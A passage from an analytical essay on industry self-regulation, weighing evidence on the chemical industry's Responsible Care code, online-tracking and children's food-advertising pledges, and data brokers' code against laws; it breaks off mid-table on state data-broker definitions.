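Researchers can check Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code, against data that the industry doesn't control. Since 1987, factories have had to report their toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the reports cover both members and non-members of the industry's association.

### A code after Bhopal

On 3 December 1984, a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate gas and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people, according to Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*. The accident also hurt other chemical companies. Insurers became reluctant to cover even businesses that handled harmless chemicals, and a Dow vice-president said his company could have the best record in the world and still be hurt by someone else's accident. King and Lenox report that the share of the public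 with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, had about 180 members, which made most of the industry's output. They ratified Responsible Care in October 1989, and the association made it a condition of membership. The code has ten guiding principles, such as reporting hazards promptly and responding to community concerns. It originally also had six detailed codes of practice, which together listed more than 100 management practices for community awareness and emergency response, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health and safety, distribution, and the care of products after sale.

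The practices concerned procedures, and each company set its own targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify an amount. King and Lenox note that a company could satisfy this by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it had expelled none when King and Lenox wrote. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

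*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes how campaigners tested the code by telephone. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group called 192 plants owned by member companies and asked nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. Of these plants, 58% responded, and 17% of those (about 19 plants) answered every question. In 1996 the association added reviews by other member companies, but the reviewers did not check whether plants were breaking the law. When the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants could and would share the required information.

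### The Toxic Substances Control Act

The same association lobbies on the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the main federal law on chemicals. The Act required the EPA to review new chemicals but let about 62,000 existing ones stay on the market without testing. To order a test of an existing chemical, the agency usually needed evidence of possible harm, which was hard to get without a test. It could ban a chemical only if no less burdensome rule would work, and in 1991 a federal court overturned most of its asbestos ban partly because the agency had not shown this. Existing chemicals therefore had something close to an exemption based on their date, as do AI systems that reach the EU market before the high-risk duties start.

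Responsible Care began 13 years after the Act, so it can't explain the original wording, but it may have helped keep the gap in place. The code's ninth principle commits members to help create "responsible laws, regulations and standards", but they can still lobby for narrow ones. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, cites Michael Givel, who used formerly confidential association documents to argue that the code was a publicity effort to stave off regulation.

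Internal documents are good evidence of a motive but weaker evidence that the code worked as intended. Congress did not reform the Act until 2016, but other rules multiplied before then, including a 1992 federal standard on process safety. An early draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that laws and regulations covered 13% of the code's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. If companies hoped the code would hold off regulation in general, it mostly failed, although the Act's gap for existing chemicals lasted 27 years after the code began.

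The 2016 amendments require the EPA to evaluate existing chemicals and let it order tests without first finding a risk. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Third Anniversary of the 2016 Amendments to TSCA* (2019), the association helped negotiate them, along with environmental, public health and labour groups. By then companies had their own reason to want a stronger federal law, because states had begun restricting chemicals themselves and the amendments limited what a state could do about a chemical once the EPA had acted on it.

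Congress is considering further changes to the Toxic Substances Control Act. *Protect the Toxic Substances Control Act from the Chemical Lobby!*, by the campaign group Clean Water Action, credits the amended law with bans on dangerous solvents such as trichloroethylene. It says that the industry wants to weaken the law, including the right of states to go further than the federal government. In August 2026 more than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026). After the November elections, Aidala (2026), whose law firm specialises in chemical regulation, wrote in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* that Congress might still renew the Act's fees before the end of the year but would probably leave its substance alone.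 No amendment has passed, so the changes that Clean Water Action describes are at most requests.

### Members' pollution from 1987 to 1996

King and Lenox combined the EPA's reports with company data for 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Members owned about a third of the facilities. To account for toxicity, they weighted 246 chemicals by the size of spill that triggers an emergency response, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and line of business would normally release that year, and scored each facility by how far its releases were above or below that level.

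Larger, better-known and more specialised chemical firms were more likely to be members. So were dirtier firms, meaning both those in more polluting lines of business and those that polluted more than others in the same line. Dirtier firms don't seem to have joined to hide behind the code, which would be adverse selection, because most of the 1990 members had probably belonged to the association before the code existed. King and Lenox found no evidence that dirty firms rushed to join later or that clean ones left.

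Neither of two statistical models showed Responsible Care members improving faster than non-members. The first adjusts for measured differences between firms, such as size and past emissions, and in it members improved more slowly. The second also removes any lasting differences between firms that the data don't measure, and in it the gap was no longer statistically significant. However, the second model can detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did.

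The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the period, so an association could truthfully report large reductions. But after 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest the code may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier, and that their models explain only a small part of the variation between firms.

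### Correcting for who joined

Comparing members with non-members can mislead in either direction because companies choose whether to join. If companies that struggle to cut pollution join to get help, members may do worse even though the code helps them. If companies that already plan to cut pollution join for the publicity, members will do better even if the code does nothing.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger handle this with instrumental variables, factors that make a company more likely to join but do not otherwise affect pollution at the plant being studied. In their example, Dow might face local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the code would cost Dow less because it would have to make some of the cuts anyway. If it joined, all its plants would become members, including one in Louisiana. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana,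 so any change there is probably due to the code. For single-plant firms, the researchers use other factors, such as whether the firm belonged to the association before the code existed.

Their draft covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and finds no significant average effect on air pollution per employee, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. In the version they published in 2013, which covers 3,278 plants, members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. That would cancel about four years of the industry's average reduction of 4% a year. The difference between the two versions suggests that the estimate depends heavily on the sample and method, but neither version supports the claim that the code cut pollution.

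The method assumes that cleaner technology does not spread between a company's plants. If Dow developed a better process in New Jersey and then used it in Louisiana, the comparison would count that improvement as an effect of the code. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's statistical checks found no sign of this problem, though they say that no test can prove an instrument valid. They suggest that the increase in pollution they found arose because some companies used membership as a substitute for reductions, a form of moral hazard.

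### Accidents

The evidence on accidents is more favourable to the code. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. They counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital, which employers must report. They estimate that the code prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 member plants a year, a reduction of 69%.

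The raw figures show the opposite. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran on the same study, lists 1.59 accidents a year per 100 members' plants and 1.12 per 100 other plants. The finding therefore depends on an estimate of how many accidents members would have had without the code. For this, the researchers again used an instrument, the share of a firm's toxic releases that consists of hazardous air pollutants. Federal law already required firms to cut these pollutants, so a firm that released a lot of them gave up little by joining. Equipment that cleans exhaust gas should not affect accidents such as falls or tank explosions.

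This method implies that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the code, almost four times the actual rate at other plants. Members do run larger plants in more polluting lines of business, but a difference that large is hard to accept. The method also implies that members would have had 6.70 accidents per 100 plants related to process safety or to breaches of the code, which is more than the estimate for all accidents, even though these are only a subset. Both estimates are significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than researchers normally use.

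A second method, propensity score matching, compares members' plants with other plants that seemed about as likely to join based on their measured characteristics. It estimates the reduction at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Matching can't correct for unmeasured differences, but its result is more believable because it implies that members would have had about twice as many accidents as non-members, rather than four times as many. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran value even this smaller reduction at $180 million a year.

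Any benefit may also have faded. Li and colleagues applied a model like Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's first one to 1995–2010 and found no significant reduction. They suggest that the code helped mainly in its early years, or that other companies caught up. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, a national commission recommended that offshore drillers set up a similar programme, although no study had yet tested whether Responsible Care reduced accidents.

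Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the code's different effects on accidents and pollution by what each costs a company. An accident can bring lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can prevent some accidents cheaply by giving more attention to safety. The code encouraged this by requiring chief executives to sign the annual reports, and executives from leading firms pressed lagging ones at regional meetings. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and a company may gain little from it because the law doesn't restrict some of the chemicals that factories must report. If this is right, peer pressure can get companies to do little beyond what is already in their interest.

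### Outside auditors from 2005

The association became stricter after researchers questioned the code's results. Barnett and King write that articles suggesting the code had not reduced members' pollution contributed to a change in the association's leadership, and that the new leaders reportedly disciplined some lax members. In 2002 the association approved mandatory certification by independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005. Members had to complete the first round by the end of 2007 and must renew their certificates every three years.

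Two studies compare members' plants with other plants before and after the change. If members' average emissions fell from 100 units to 80 while non-members' fell from 60 to 45, this method would attribute the 5-unit difference between the two reductions to certification. It removes any fixed difference between the groups and any trend they share. Both studies also correct for firms' choice to join.

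Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. The 2013 draft had reported a reduction that did not hold up in the published study. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period. Certification could still have had an effect too small to detect.

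A likely reason for the disappointing results is that certification requires a company to have a management system for setting goals and reviewing progress, but does not limit emissions. A plant with good procedures could in principle pass an audit while releasing more than it did the year before. By 2005 the law also required most of what was in the original code, so an auditor had less to add.

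### Accidents at other companies

Even if the code did little for the environment, it seems to have helped the industry financially. Barnett and King studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that killed or injured someone, excluding Bhopal. For each accident, they measured how far the share prices of other companies with chemical operations moved over the next five days, compared with the change expected from overall stock market movements.

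Before Bhopal, an average accident cut the share price of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of the code, the loss was about 1.1%, or $11 million for a company worth $1 billion. After the code began, the loss was negligible, because accidents at members' plants did less damage to the rest of the industry. Members were no better protected from other companies' accidents than non-members, so companies outside the association benefited without paying for the code.

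Barnett and King think communication explains this better than performance does. Members gave thousands of plant tours, the association spent millions of dollars on advertising, and large firms helped small ones respond to emergencies. A city manager who toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had his earlier fears, though he did not expect the industry to be safe all the time. The researchers did not measure how much outreach each company did, so this explanation is plausible but untested. They also checked whether investors were just forgetting Bhopal, and found that the time since the disaster did not explain the pattern.

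Share prices reflect what investors expect, including the cost of new regulation and lost customers. The results therefore suggest that the code made investors think those costs were less likely, although members were reducing pollution no faster than other companies. Investors were not necessarily misled, because if the code did prevent some accidents, they had reason to treat each remaining one as less of a warning about the whole industry.

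### The association's own figures

The American Chemistry Council publishes a yearly sheet of its members' results, *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers*. The table compares the 2024 and 2025 sheets, which both measure changes since 2017.

| Measure | 2024 sheet | 2025 sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Sulphur oxides | Emissions down 45% | Emissions intensity down 39% |
| Nitrogen oxides | Emissions down 19% | Emissions intensity down 15% |
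| Hazardous air pollutants | Up 2%, with 14% more facilities reporting | Down 6% |
| Greenhouse gases | Intensity down 14% | Intensity down 14% |
| Energy | Intensity down 5% | Intensity down 5% |
| Water | Consumption down 5% | Not listed |

Intensity normally means the amount per unit of output. It is a fair measure of how cleanly a company makes its products, but people living near a plant are exposed to the total amount. If a plant's output grows by 20% while its emissions per tonne fall by 15%, its total emissions rise by 2%.

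Because the measure changed and output is not in either sheet, it is also impossible to tell whether sulphur emissions rose or fell between the two. If output was the same as in 2017, total emissions were 45% below the 2017 level in the first sheet and 39% below it in the second, an increase of about 11%. If output had fallen to about 90% of its 2017 level, total emissions would be the same in both sheets.

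The association's explanation for the 2024 increase in hazardous air pollutants is reasonable, since 14% more facilities reported and pollution rose only 2%, so the average per reporting facility fell by about a tenth. The 2025 sheet does not give the number of reporting facilities, so the 6% reduction can't be checked the same way. Neither sheet weights the pollutants by toxicity or compares members with non-members, as King and Lenox did using the EPA's reports.

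## Advertising codes on tracking and on food for children

Outsiders can check an advertising code more directly than a chemical industry code because advertisements are public. Researchers have checked codes on online tracking and on food marketing to children. A code can fail because members break their promises, or because the promises, even when kept, don't cover most of the harm. The tracking code had both problems, while the food pledges mostly had the second.

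### The tracking code and its 2011 audit

Advertising networks place advertisements on many websites and record which pages each browser visits to guess what its user might buy. In 1999 several networks founded the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) and proposed principles to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency. The FTC called the principles "a solid self-regulatory scheme" in 2000 but still recommended a law, because a code could not bind companies that refused to join or later left. Congress never passed one. When the FTC took up the subject again in 2009, the NAI and other advertising associations formed the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), which published its own code. Komanduri, Shay and colleagues (2011), in *AdChoices?*, describe this as an effort to avoid new legislation.

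Members promised to state on their websites what data they collected and how they used it, and to let people opt out. They also promised that pages with targeted advertisements would link to an explanation, now usually through the small blue AdChoices icon in the corner of an advertisement. The code's definitions narrowed these promises. It covered only tracking across the sites of unrelated companies, so a company could still track people on its own site. Opting out stopped the targeted advertisements but not necessarily the data collection.

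Komanduri and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University checked all 66 NAI members against ten requirements in February and March 2011. They read the members' privacy policies, tested both associations' opt-out pages, and looked for notices on 164 pages of popular websites that carried suitable advertisements.

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| Describe the targeting, explain how the company uses the data, and offer an opt-out | All 66 members |
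| State what types of data the company collects | 65 members (98%) |
| State how long the company keeps the data | 56 members (85%) |
| State that the company follows the DAA's principles | 1 member (2%) |
| Link to an explanation on pages with targeted advertisements | 35% of pages |
| Record each opt-out for at least five years | Failures at three web domains in February and two in March |

The opt-out tools were also unreliable. In February the DAA's page failed to record an opt-out from one company in each of three browsers. People who opted out of every NAI member at once got a two-year opt-out from Advertising.com, while those who opted out of that company alone got one lasting 88 years. An opt-out also didn't cover companies that joined later, and membership had almost doubled in a year.

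The 35% figure is less precise than the others because the researchers could not tell which advertisements were targeted. They relied on industry estimates that about 80% were, so most of the pages should have had a notice. The DAA's programme was also only five months old, and compliance was rising. In its own report for 2010, the NAI had found that the "vast majority" of the 34 members it examined met their obligations. This is roughly true for website notices, which are the easiest obligation to meet.

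The 58 members that explained what an opt-out meant gave different answers, all of which complied with the code. Of these members, 22 said they would stop collecting data or tracking the user. Another 31 promised only that the user would not see targeted advertisements, and 4 of those said outright that they would go on collecting information.

### How many people opted out

*Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* used sales records from an advertising exchange to measure how many people used the AdChoices opt-out. Only 0.23% of the advertisements shown to Americans went to people who had opted out. Those advertisements earned 52% less than comparable ones.

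One explanation is that few people mind being tracked when they have a choice. Google told the government in 2010 that for every user who opted out through its settings page, about four edited their interest categories and ten changed nothing. But these figures cover only people who found the page, and most people may never find it. In an earlier study that Komanduri and colleagues cite, only 11% of participants could work out what the NAI's opt-out site was for.

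The low number also made the code cheap for the industry. If 0.23% of advertisements lose 52% of their price, the exchange's revenue falls by about 0.12%. A March 2013 survey found that 18% of web users had turned on Do Not Track, a browser setting that asks every website not to track them, according to NDTV's *Do Not Track rules for Web a step closer to an agreement*. If websites had honoured all those requests and the price difference had been the same, revenue would have fallen by about 9%. The real loss would probably have been smaller, because advertisers would still have wanted to reach those people. Even so, the industry stood to lose far more from a browser setting than from an icon on the advertisement.

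### What "tracking" meant

Browsers could send the Do Not Track signal, but websites needed to know how to respond. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, formed a working group of companies, researchers and privacy advocates to decide. In February 2012 the DAA said it expected to add browser signals to its own programme within nine months, according to W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013).

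The group had been arguing about the word "tracking" since its first month. W3C's *What is the definition of tracking?* (2011) records that some members thought it meant following everything a user did, including on a single site, while others thought it meant following a user from one company's site to another's. It links to more than 200 emails on the question.

In 2013 the DAA responded to growing use of the Do Not Track signal by proposing a narrower meaning for it, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013). The proposal would have limited how companies kept the addresses of the pages a person visited, but let them continue collecting and using general interests such as "interested in travel".

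Suppose a woman turns on Do Not Track, looks at flights on a travel site and then reads a newspaper's site that uses the same advertising network.

| What happens | All activity counts | Only activity across sites counts | DAA proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newspaper records which of its own articles she reads | Tracking | Not tracking | Not tracking |
| The network keeps a list of the pages she visited on both sites | Tracking | Tracking | Tracking |
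| The network keeps only the label "interested in travel" and shows her hotel advertisements | Tracking | Tracking | Not tracking |

Under the DAA proposal, a user who asked websites not to track her would still have seen targeted advertisements. Out-Law's *Targeted advertising to be subject to 'do not track' standard* reports that the DAA wanted people to control those advertisements through its own opt-out instead. The group's chairs rejected the proposal in July 2013. One of them, the law professor Peter Swire, told reporters that the "public meaning of Do Not Track is to limit behavioral advertising".

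The DAA then left the group and, in a letter published by the Center for Digital Democracy, accused Swire of abandoning W3C's procedures. Privacy advocates were also losing patience. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher, complained that the group was 18 months behind schedule and proposed a plan that would have ended the talks without a result, according to AdExchanger's *Privacy Advocates Reach For Cyanide Pill On ‘Do Not Track’ Process*. Advertisers also reasonably objected to browsers that turned the signal on by default, since it might not reflect the user's choice. The group had agreed in 2012 that browsers should not do this.

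The group later settled on a definition that covered advertising networks and other third parties but not companies such as Amazon on their own sites. The DAA asked W3C to abandon the work anyway (MediaPost's *Ad Industry Urges Web Standards Group To Abandon Do-Not-Track Effort*). W3C closed the group in January 2019, explaining that "adoption has not proceeded" (Jia (2019)).

The advertising industry therefore lost the argument over the definition but did not have to change anything. Do Not Track was voluntary, so a company that disliked the definition could ignore the signal. A broad definition in a statute would have bound the companies that opposed it.

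### "Child-directed" and "better for you"

Food companies have made similar promises about advertising to children. In the main American scheme, the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative, begun in 2006, they pledge to advertise only "better-for-you" products in "child-directed" programmes. *Trends in Children's Exposure to Food and Beverage Advertising on Television* (Powell, Leider and colleagues, 2024) describes the special meanings of both terms.

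A programme was child-directed if children aged 2 to 11 made up at least 35% of its audience, a threshold the scheme later lowered to 30%. The test therefore depends on the proportion of children watching, not their number. At first each company decided which of its products counted as "better for you". The scheme introduced common limits on calories, saturated fat, sodium and sugar in 2014 and revised them in 2020, but the limits still vary by type of food. *Food Advertisement and Marketing Policies Aimed at Reducing Childhood Obesity* points out that the American limits apply to the serving size on the label, so a company can meet them by making the serving smaller.

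Industry reports have put compliance with such pledges at 98% or higher. In a 2013 review of studies from several countries, Galbraith-Emami and Lobstein contrasted these reports with independent surveys, which found that children still saw a great deal of advertising for unhealthy food. Both kinds of evidence can be accurate because they measure different things.

A cereal company shows 17 advertisements a day for a sugary cereal, then signs a pledge with a 30% threshold.

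| Programme | Children watching | Children's share of audience | Advertisements before the pledge | After, if the company drops the banned ones | After, if it moves three of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoons | 100,000 | 67% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Talent show | 400,000 | 20% | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Football match | 150,000 | 10% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total views by children | | | 3.3 million | 2.3 million | 3.5 million |

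If the company drops the ten cartoon advertisements, children's exposure falls by 30%, the most the pledge can achieve here. If it moves three of them to the talent show and drops the other seven, exposure rises by 6%, because four times as many children watch the talent show as the cartoons. The company complies fully with the pledge in both cases, since the talent show has even more adult viewers and so isn't child-directed.

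### What American children saw

The real figures partly follow this pattern. On children's channels in 2021, 99.8% of the pledge companies' food advertisements that children saw were for brands with approved products, according to *Are U.S. food and beverage companies now advertising healthy products to children*. Independent researchers calculated that figure, so the evidence of high compliance does not come only from the industry.

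Powell and colleagues used television ratings to count the food advertisements children saw between 2013 and 2022, including those for restaurants. For children aged 6 to 11, the number fell from 4,860 a year to 1,046. On children's programmes it fell more steeply, from 1,745 to 52. By 2022, only 5% of the food advertisements these children saw were on programmes that met the 35% test. Even a 20% threshold would have covered only 18% of those advertisements.

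These declines are partly due to children watching much less traditional television, and earlier studies attributed most of the decline to this. But advertisements from pledge companies fell by 84%, compared with 71% for other companies, so the pledge may have had some effect. Pledge companies may also have moved faster to online advertising, which the ratings don't cover.

The advertised products also improved. Powell and colleagues judged them by guidelines that four federal agencies developed, which set limits on saturated fat, trans fat, sugar and sodium. In 2013, 95% of the pledge companies' food and drink advertisements that children aged 6 to 11 saw on children's programmes were for products that exceeded at least one limit. By 2022, after the introduction of common limits, the share had fallen to 51%. About half of the advertisements were therefore still for products that failed the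 federal guidelines, although nearly all complied with the industry's own rules.

Results from other countries vary. In Toronto, children saw 20% fewer food advertisements in May 2019 than in May 2011, but almost six times as many for regular soft drinks (*Children’s measured exposure to food and beverage advertising on television in Toronto*). In Malaysia, which has two self-regulation policies, popular children's channels showed 2.4 advertisements an hour in 2020 for foods that nutrition standards would not permit, and 2.7 in 2022, which was not a significant change (*Scrutinizing the impact of two self-regulation policies on unhealthy food marketing*).

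### Laws compared with pledges

Boyland, McGale and colleagues (2022) reviewed 44 studies for the World Health Organization in *Systematic review of the effect of policies to restrict the marketing*. Ten studies compared a mandatory policy with none, 29 compared a voluntary policy with none, and four compared the two directly. Mandatory policies mostly had desirable effects, while voluntary ones mostly had undesirable effects. Mandatory policies also did better in the direct comparisons. Boyland and colleagues recommend that governments prioritise mandatory rules, though they rate the certainty of the evidence as low or very low.

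In 33 of the studies, researchers compared children's exposure to marketing with and without a policy. Sorting these studies by method makes the difference in exposure look smaller.

| Kind of study | Better | No difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, before and after | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Voluntary code, before and after | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Voluntary code, members compared with other companies | 0 | 1 | 11 |

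Most of these results are only tendencies, not clear statistical effects. Across all studies of voluntary codes, only 8 of 26 results were favourable, compared with 5 of 7 for laws. But 11 of the 13 unfavourable results for voluntary codes come from studies that compared members with non-members. Companies that sign a food pledge are often the ones that advertise most to children, just as the chemical companies in Responsible Care already polluted more than others before they joined. In the before-and-after studies, 8 of 14 voluntary codes had favourable results, which is closer to the rate for laws. Those studies may make both kinds of rule look more effective than they were if children's viewing was falling anyway.

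Laws seem to have a clearer effect than self-regulation on what people buy. Boyland and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which sales of junk food per person fell significantly in countries with government rules but not in those with self-regulation. After Britain restricted television advertising between 2007 and 2009, households with children spent £6.20 less per person each quarter on foods high in fat, sugar or salt. However, one American study found that households with children bought bubble gum less often after the voluntary pledge began.

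A law can also fail because of a narrow definition. Britain's rules applied to children's channels and to programmes "of particular appeal" to children. Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, found that children's exposure in and around those programmes fell by 52%. But independent researchers who counted all commercial channels found no reduction, because companies had moved their advertisements to adult programmes that many children watched. Like the cereal company in the invented schedule, the British companies could comply fully because the rules, though legally binding, didn't cover programmes like the talent show.

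### Complaints from competitors

The National Advertising Division is the best evidence that advertising codes can be effective. The American advertising industry set it up in 1971 to judge whether national advertisements are truthful. It looks for misleading claims itself, but most cases come from competitors. If a phone company advertises the fastest network, for example, a rival can challenge the claim. The division asks the advertiser for its evidence, publishes a decision, and may recommend that the company change or drop the claim. The losing side can appeal to a separate panel. If the advertiser refuses to take part or to comply, the division can refer the case to the FTC, which can act under the law against deceptive advertising.

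The division reports that advertisers comply with its recommendations in more than 90% of cases, and often gives a figure of about 95%. As with the food pledges, this number comes from the organisation that runs the programme. It mainly reflects whether advertisers agree to follow a decision, and it excludes misleading claims that nobody challenged. But it is more believable than most self-reported figures, because the competitor that brought the case will notice if the advertisement keeps running and has a strong incentive to complain again.

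BBB National Programs, the non-profit that runs the division, also runs the American food pledge, so the difference in results probably doesn't come from the people in charge. In a case about a false claim, the division's remedy removes the harm because the advertisement stops running, whereas a company that drops a sugary cereal from cartoons can still show it to the same children elsewhere. Companies also lose sales when a competitor exaggerates, so they will pay to investigate and bring a case. An advertising network loses no money when another one ignores an opt-out, and a cereal maker gains little by reporting a practice it may want to use itself.

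The division also depends on a law that already bans deceptive advertising. A company that ignores the division's decision risks a federal investigation, and rivals can sue over false claims whatever the division decides. The code makes that law faster and cheaper to apply, whereas the NAI and the DAA wrote their codes when there was no general federal law on online tracking.

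## Data brokers' code and the laws that followed

Data brokers also wrote a code of conduct when no federal law covered most of what they sold. A data broker collects personal information about people who are not its customers and sells it to others. In the 1990s some brokers called themselves individual reference services, because police forces, banks, lawyers and journalists paid them to find people or confirm their identities. The code lasted less than four years. Several states later passed laws on data brokers, but many brokers do not comply.

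### The Individual Reference Services Group

In June 1996 the database company LEXIS-NEXIS launched P-Trak, which let subscribers look up people's addresses and Social Security numbers. It stopped displaying the Social Security numbers about a week later, after many people called, but word spread online and thousands more people complained that autumn. Three senators asked the FTC to study such services. The FTC announced its study in March 1997, and at its workshop that June the companies said they had formed the Individual Reference Services Group and would draft rules for themselves.

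In December 1997, fourteen companies, including the three national credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and Trans Union), signed the Individual Reference Services Group's *Individual Reference Services Industry Principles*. The code restricted who could buy "non-public information", which it defined to exclude anything that was available to the general public or came from a public record. The main non-public source was the credit header, the part of a credit report that identifies a person by name, birth date, Social Security number, addresses and telephone number. The code left public records "usable without restriction unless legally prohibited".

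The FTC found that dozens of government bodies held records containing Social Security numbers. Whether a customer could get a number therefore depended on where the company had found it.

| Customer | Number from a credit header | Same number from a public record |
|---|---|---|
| Approved subscriber, such as a police force | Full number | Full number |
| Professional or business user, such as a bank | Partly masked | Full number |
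| Anyone else | Not available | Full number |

The code had stronger enforcement than most. An outside professional had to review each company every year, and the public could see a summary, although the companies chose the reviewers' criteria. Members also promised not to sell non-public information to any service that broke the rules. Since the credit bureaus were the only primary suppliers of credit headers, a service that broke the rules could lose its best source of current addresses. The chemical industry's association had no comparable penalty.

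However, people could opt out only of sales to the general public, not of sales to businesses. They also had no right to see the public records that a service had collected about them. The FTC considered this the most important gap, because a service could copy a record wrongly or attach it to someone else with the same name. The group replied in its *Industry Principles — Commentary* (1997) that searching so many databases would be a huge burden and that automation had made copying errors rare. It promised to reconsider after 18 months.

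The FTC still advised Congress to give the group a chance to show that its principles worked. Because the FTC gave the code as its reason, this is unusually good evidence that a code held off regulation, though weaker evidence that it stopped a law, since Congress might not have passed one anyway. The group saw the advice as a success. In comments to financial regulators, the Individual Reference Services Group (2000) pointed out that the FTC had urged legislation in other areas of privacy but not in this one.

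### Why the group closed

In 1999 Congress passed the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which lets people stop financial institutions from sharing their "nonpublic personal information" with most outside companies. In its March 2000 comments, the group asked regulators to limit this term to information that was financial in itself, which would have excluded names, addresses and Social Security numbers. The regulators refused, and the group and Trans Union sued them.

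The Individual Reference Services Group and Trans Union lost their case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in April 2001. In *Individual Reference Services Group, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, the judge held that regulators could protect any information a customer gives a bank to get a loan, including an address, and that Trans Union was itself a financial institution under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Companies had to comply fully by July 2001. In September the group announced that it was closing because the Act now regulated the information its code had covered.

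In *Many Failures*, a history published by the World Privacy Forum, a privacy advocacy organization, Gellman and Dixon (2011) call this explanation deceptive. They argue that the Act did not cover the group's members, that it was already almost two years old, and that the members had lost interest because they no longer feared regulation. But the Act did cover at least one member, Trans Union. Its age also matters less than they suggest, because full compliance with its rules had become mandatory only two months earlier.

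They are right that the Act did not replace the whole code. GAO, the audit office of Congress, later found that the Act applied only to information obtained by or from a financial institution. Brokers also sold non-public information from other sources, and the yearly reviews covering it ended with the code.

It is hard to tell how well the code worked. The Individual Reference Services Group said that every signatory had passed its first review by March 1999 and that the group had stopped some websites from selling Social Security numbers. Gellman and Dixon found signs that at least some members had been reviewed, but they found no reports on the group's website. They base their claim that members lost interest on reports from the time that they don't name, but it fits the history of other privacy codes. The Network Advertising Initiative, for example, began with 12 members and had two by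 2002, after the FTC had turned its attention elsewhere.

### What counts as a consumer report

The older Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives people much stronger rights, but only over a "consumer report". A company may sell a consumer report only for purposes the Act permits, must let people see their files, and must investigate any errors they report. The definition has three parts:

- A consumer reporting agency, such as a credit bureau, supplies the information.
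- The information bears on a person's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life.
- Someone uses it, expects to use it or collected it to help decide whether the person qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or another purpose listed in the Act.

In 2000 the FTC decided that credit headers did not meet the second part of the definition, because a name and address reveal nothing about whether someone repays debts. A marketing list sold by a credit bureau can contain the same names and addresses and still be a consumer report, because being on the list can reveal something lenders consider, such as having a car loan. A federal appeals court accepted this reasoning in April 2001.

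In December 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which now writes most of the rules under the 1970 Act, tried to close this gap by proposing to treat credit headers as consumer reports. The proposal would also have applied the Act to brokers that sold people's incomes, credit scores or debt records, whatever the buyer wanted the information for. The Financial Technology Association, a trade group, asked the government to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it exceeded the bureau's powers and would make fraud harder to detect. The bureau withdrew it in May 2025.

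This change matches the request, but the proposal would probably have failed without the letter. The bureau's new leaders wanted less regulation and withdrew dozens of its guidance documents in the same month.

The Individual Reference Services Group had already made the argument about fraud in 2000. The argument is partly right, because a bank that checks an applicant's address against a credit header can catch someone using a stolen identity. But it justifies an exemption for fraud checks, not for every sale of a credit header.

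### Four definitions of a data broker

States have regulated data brokers mainly by making them register. Vermont's register opened in 2019, and California, Texas and Oregon also have one. Their laws define a broker in different ways.

| State | Who is a data broker | Firms under federal credit and financial privacy laws |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont | A business that knowingly collects and sells or licenses information about people with whom it has no direct relationship | No general exemption |
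| California | Much the same as Vermont | Exempt to the extent that those laws cover them |
| Texas | A business that earns most of its revenue from personal data it did not collect from the people themselves | Financial institutions exempt, and credit bureaus exempt for activities that credit law covers |
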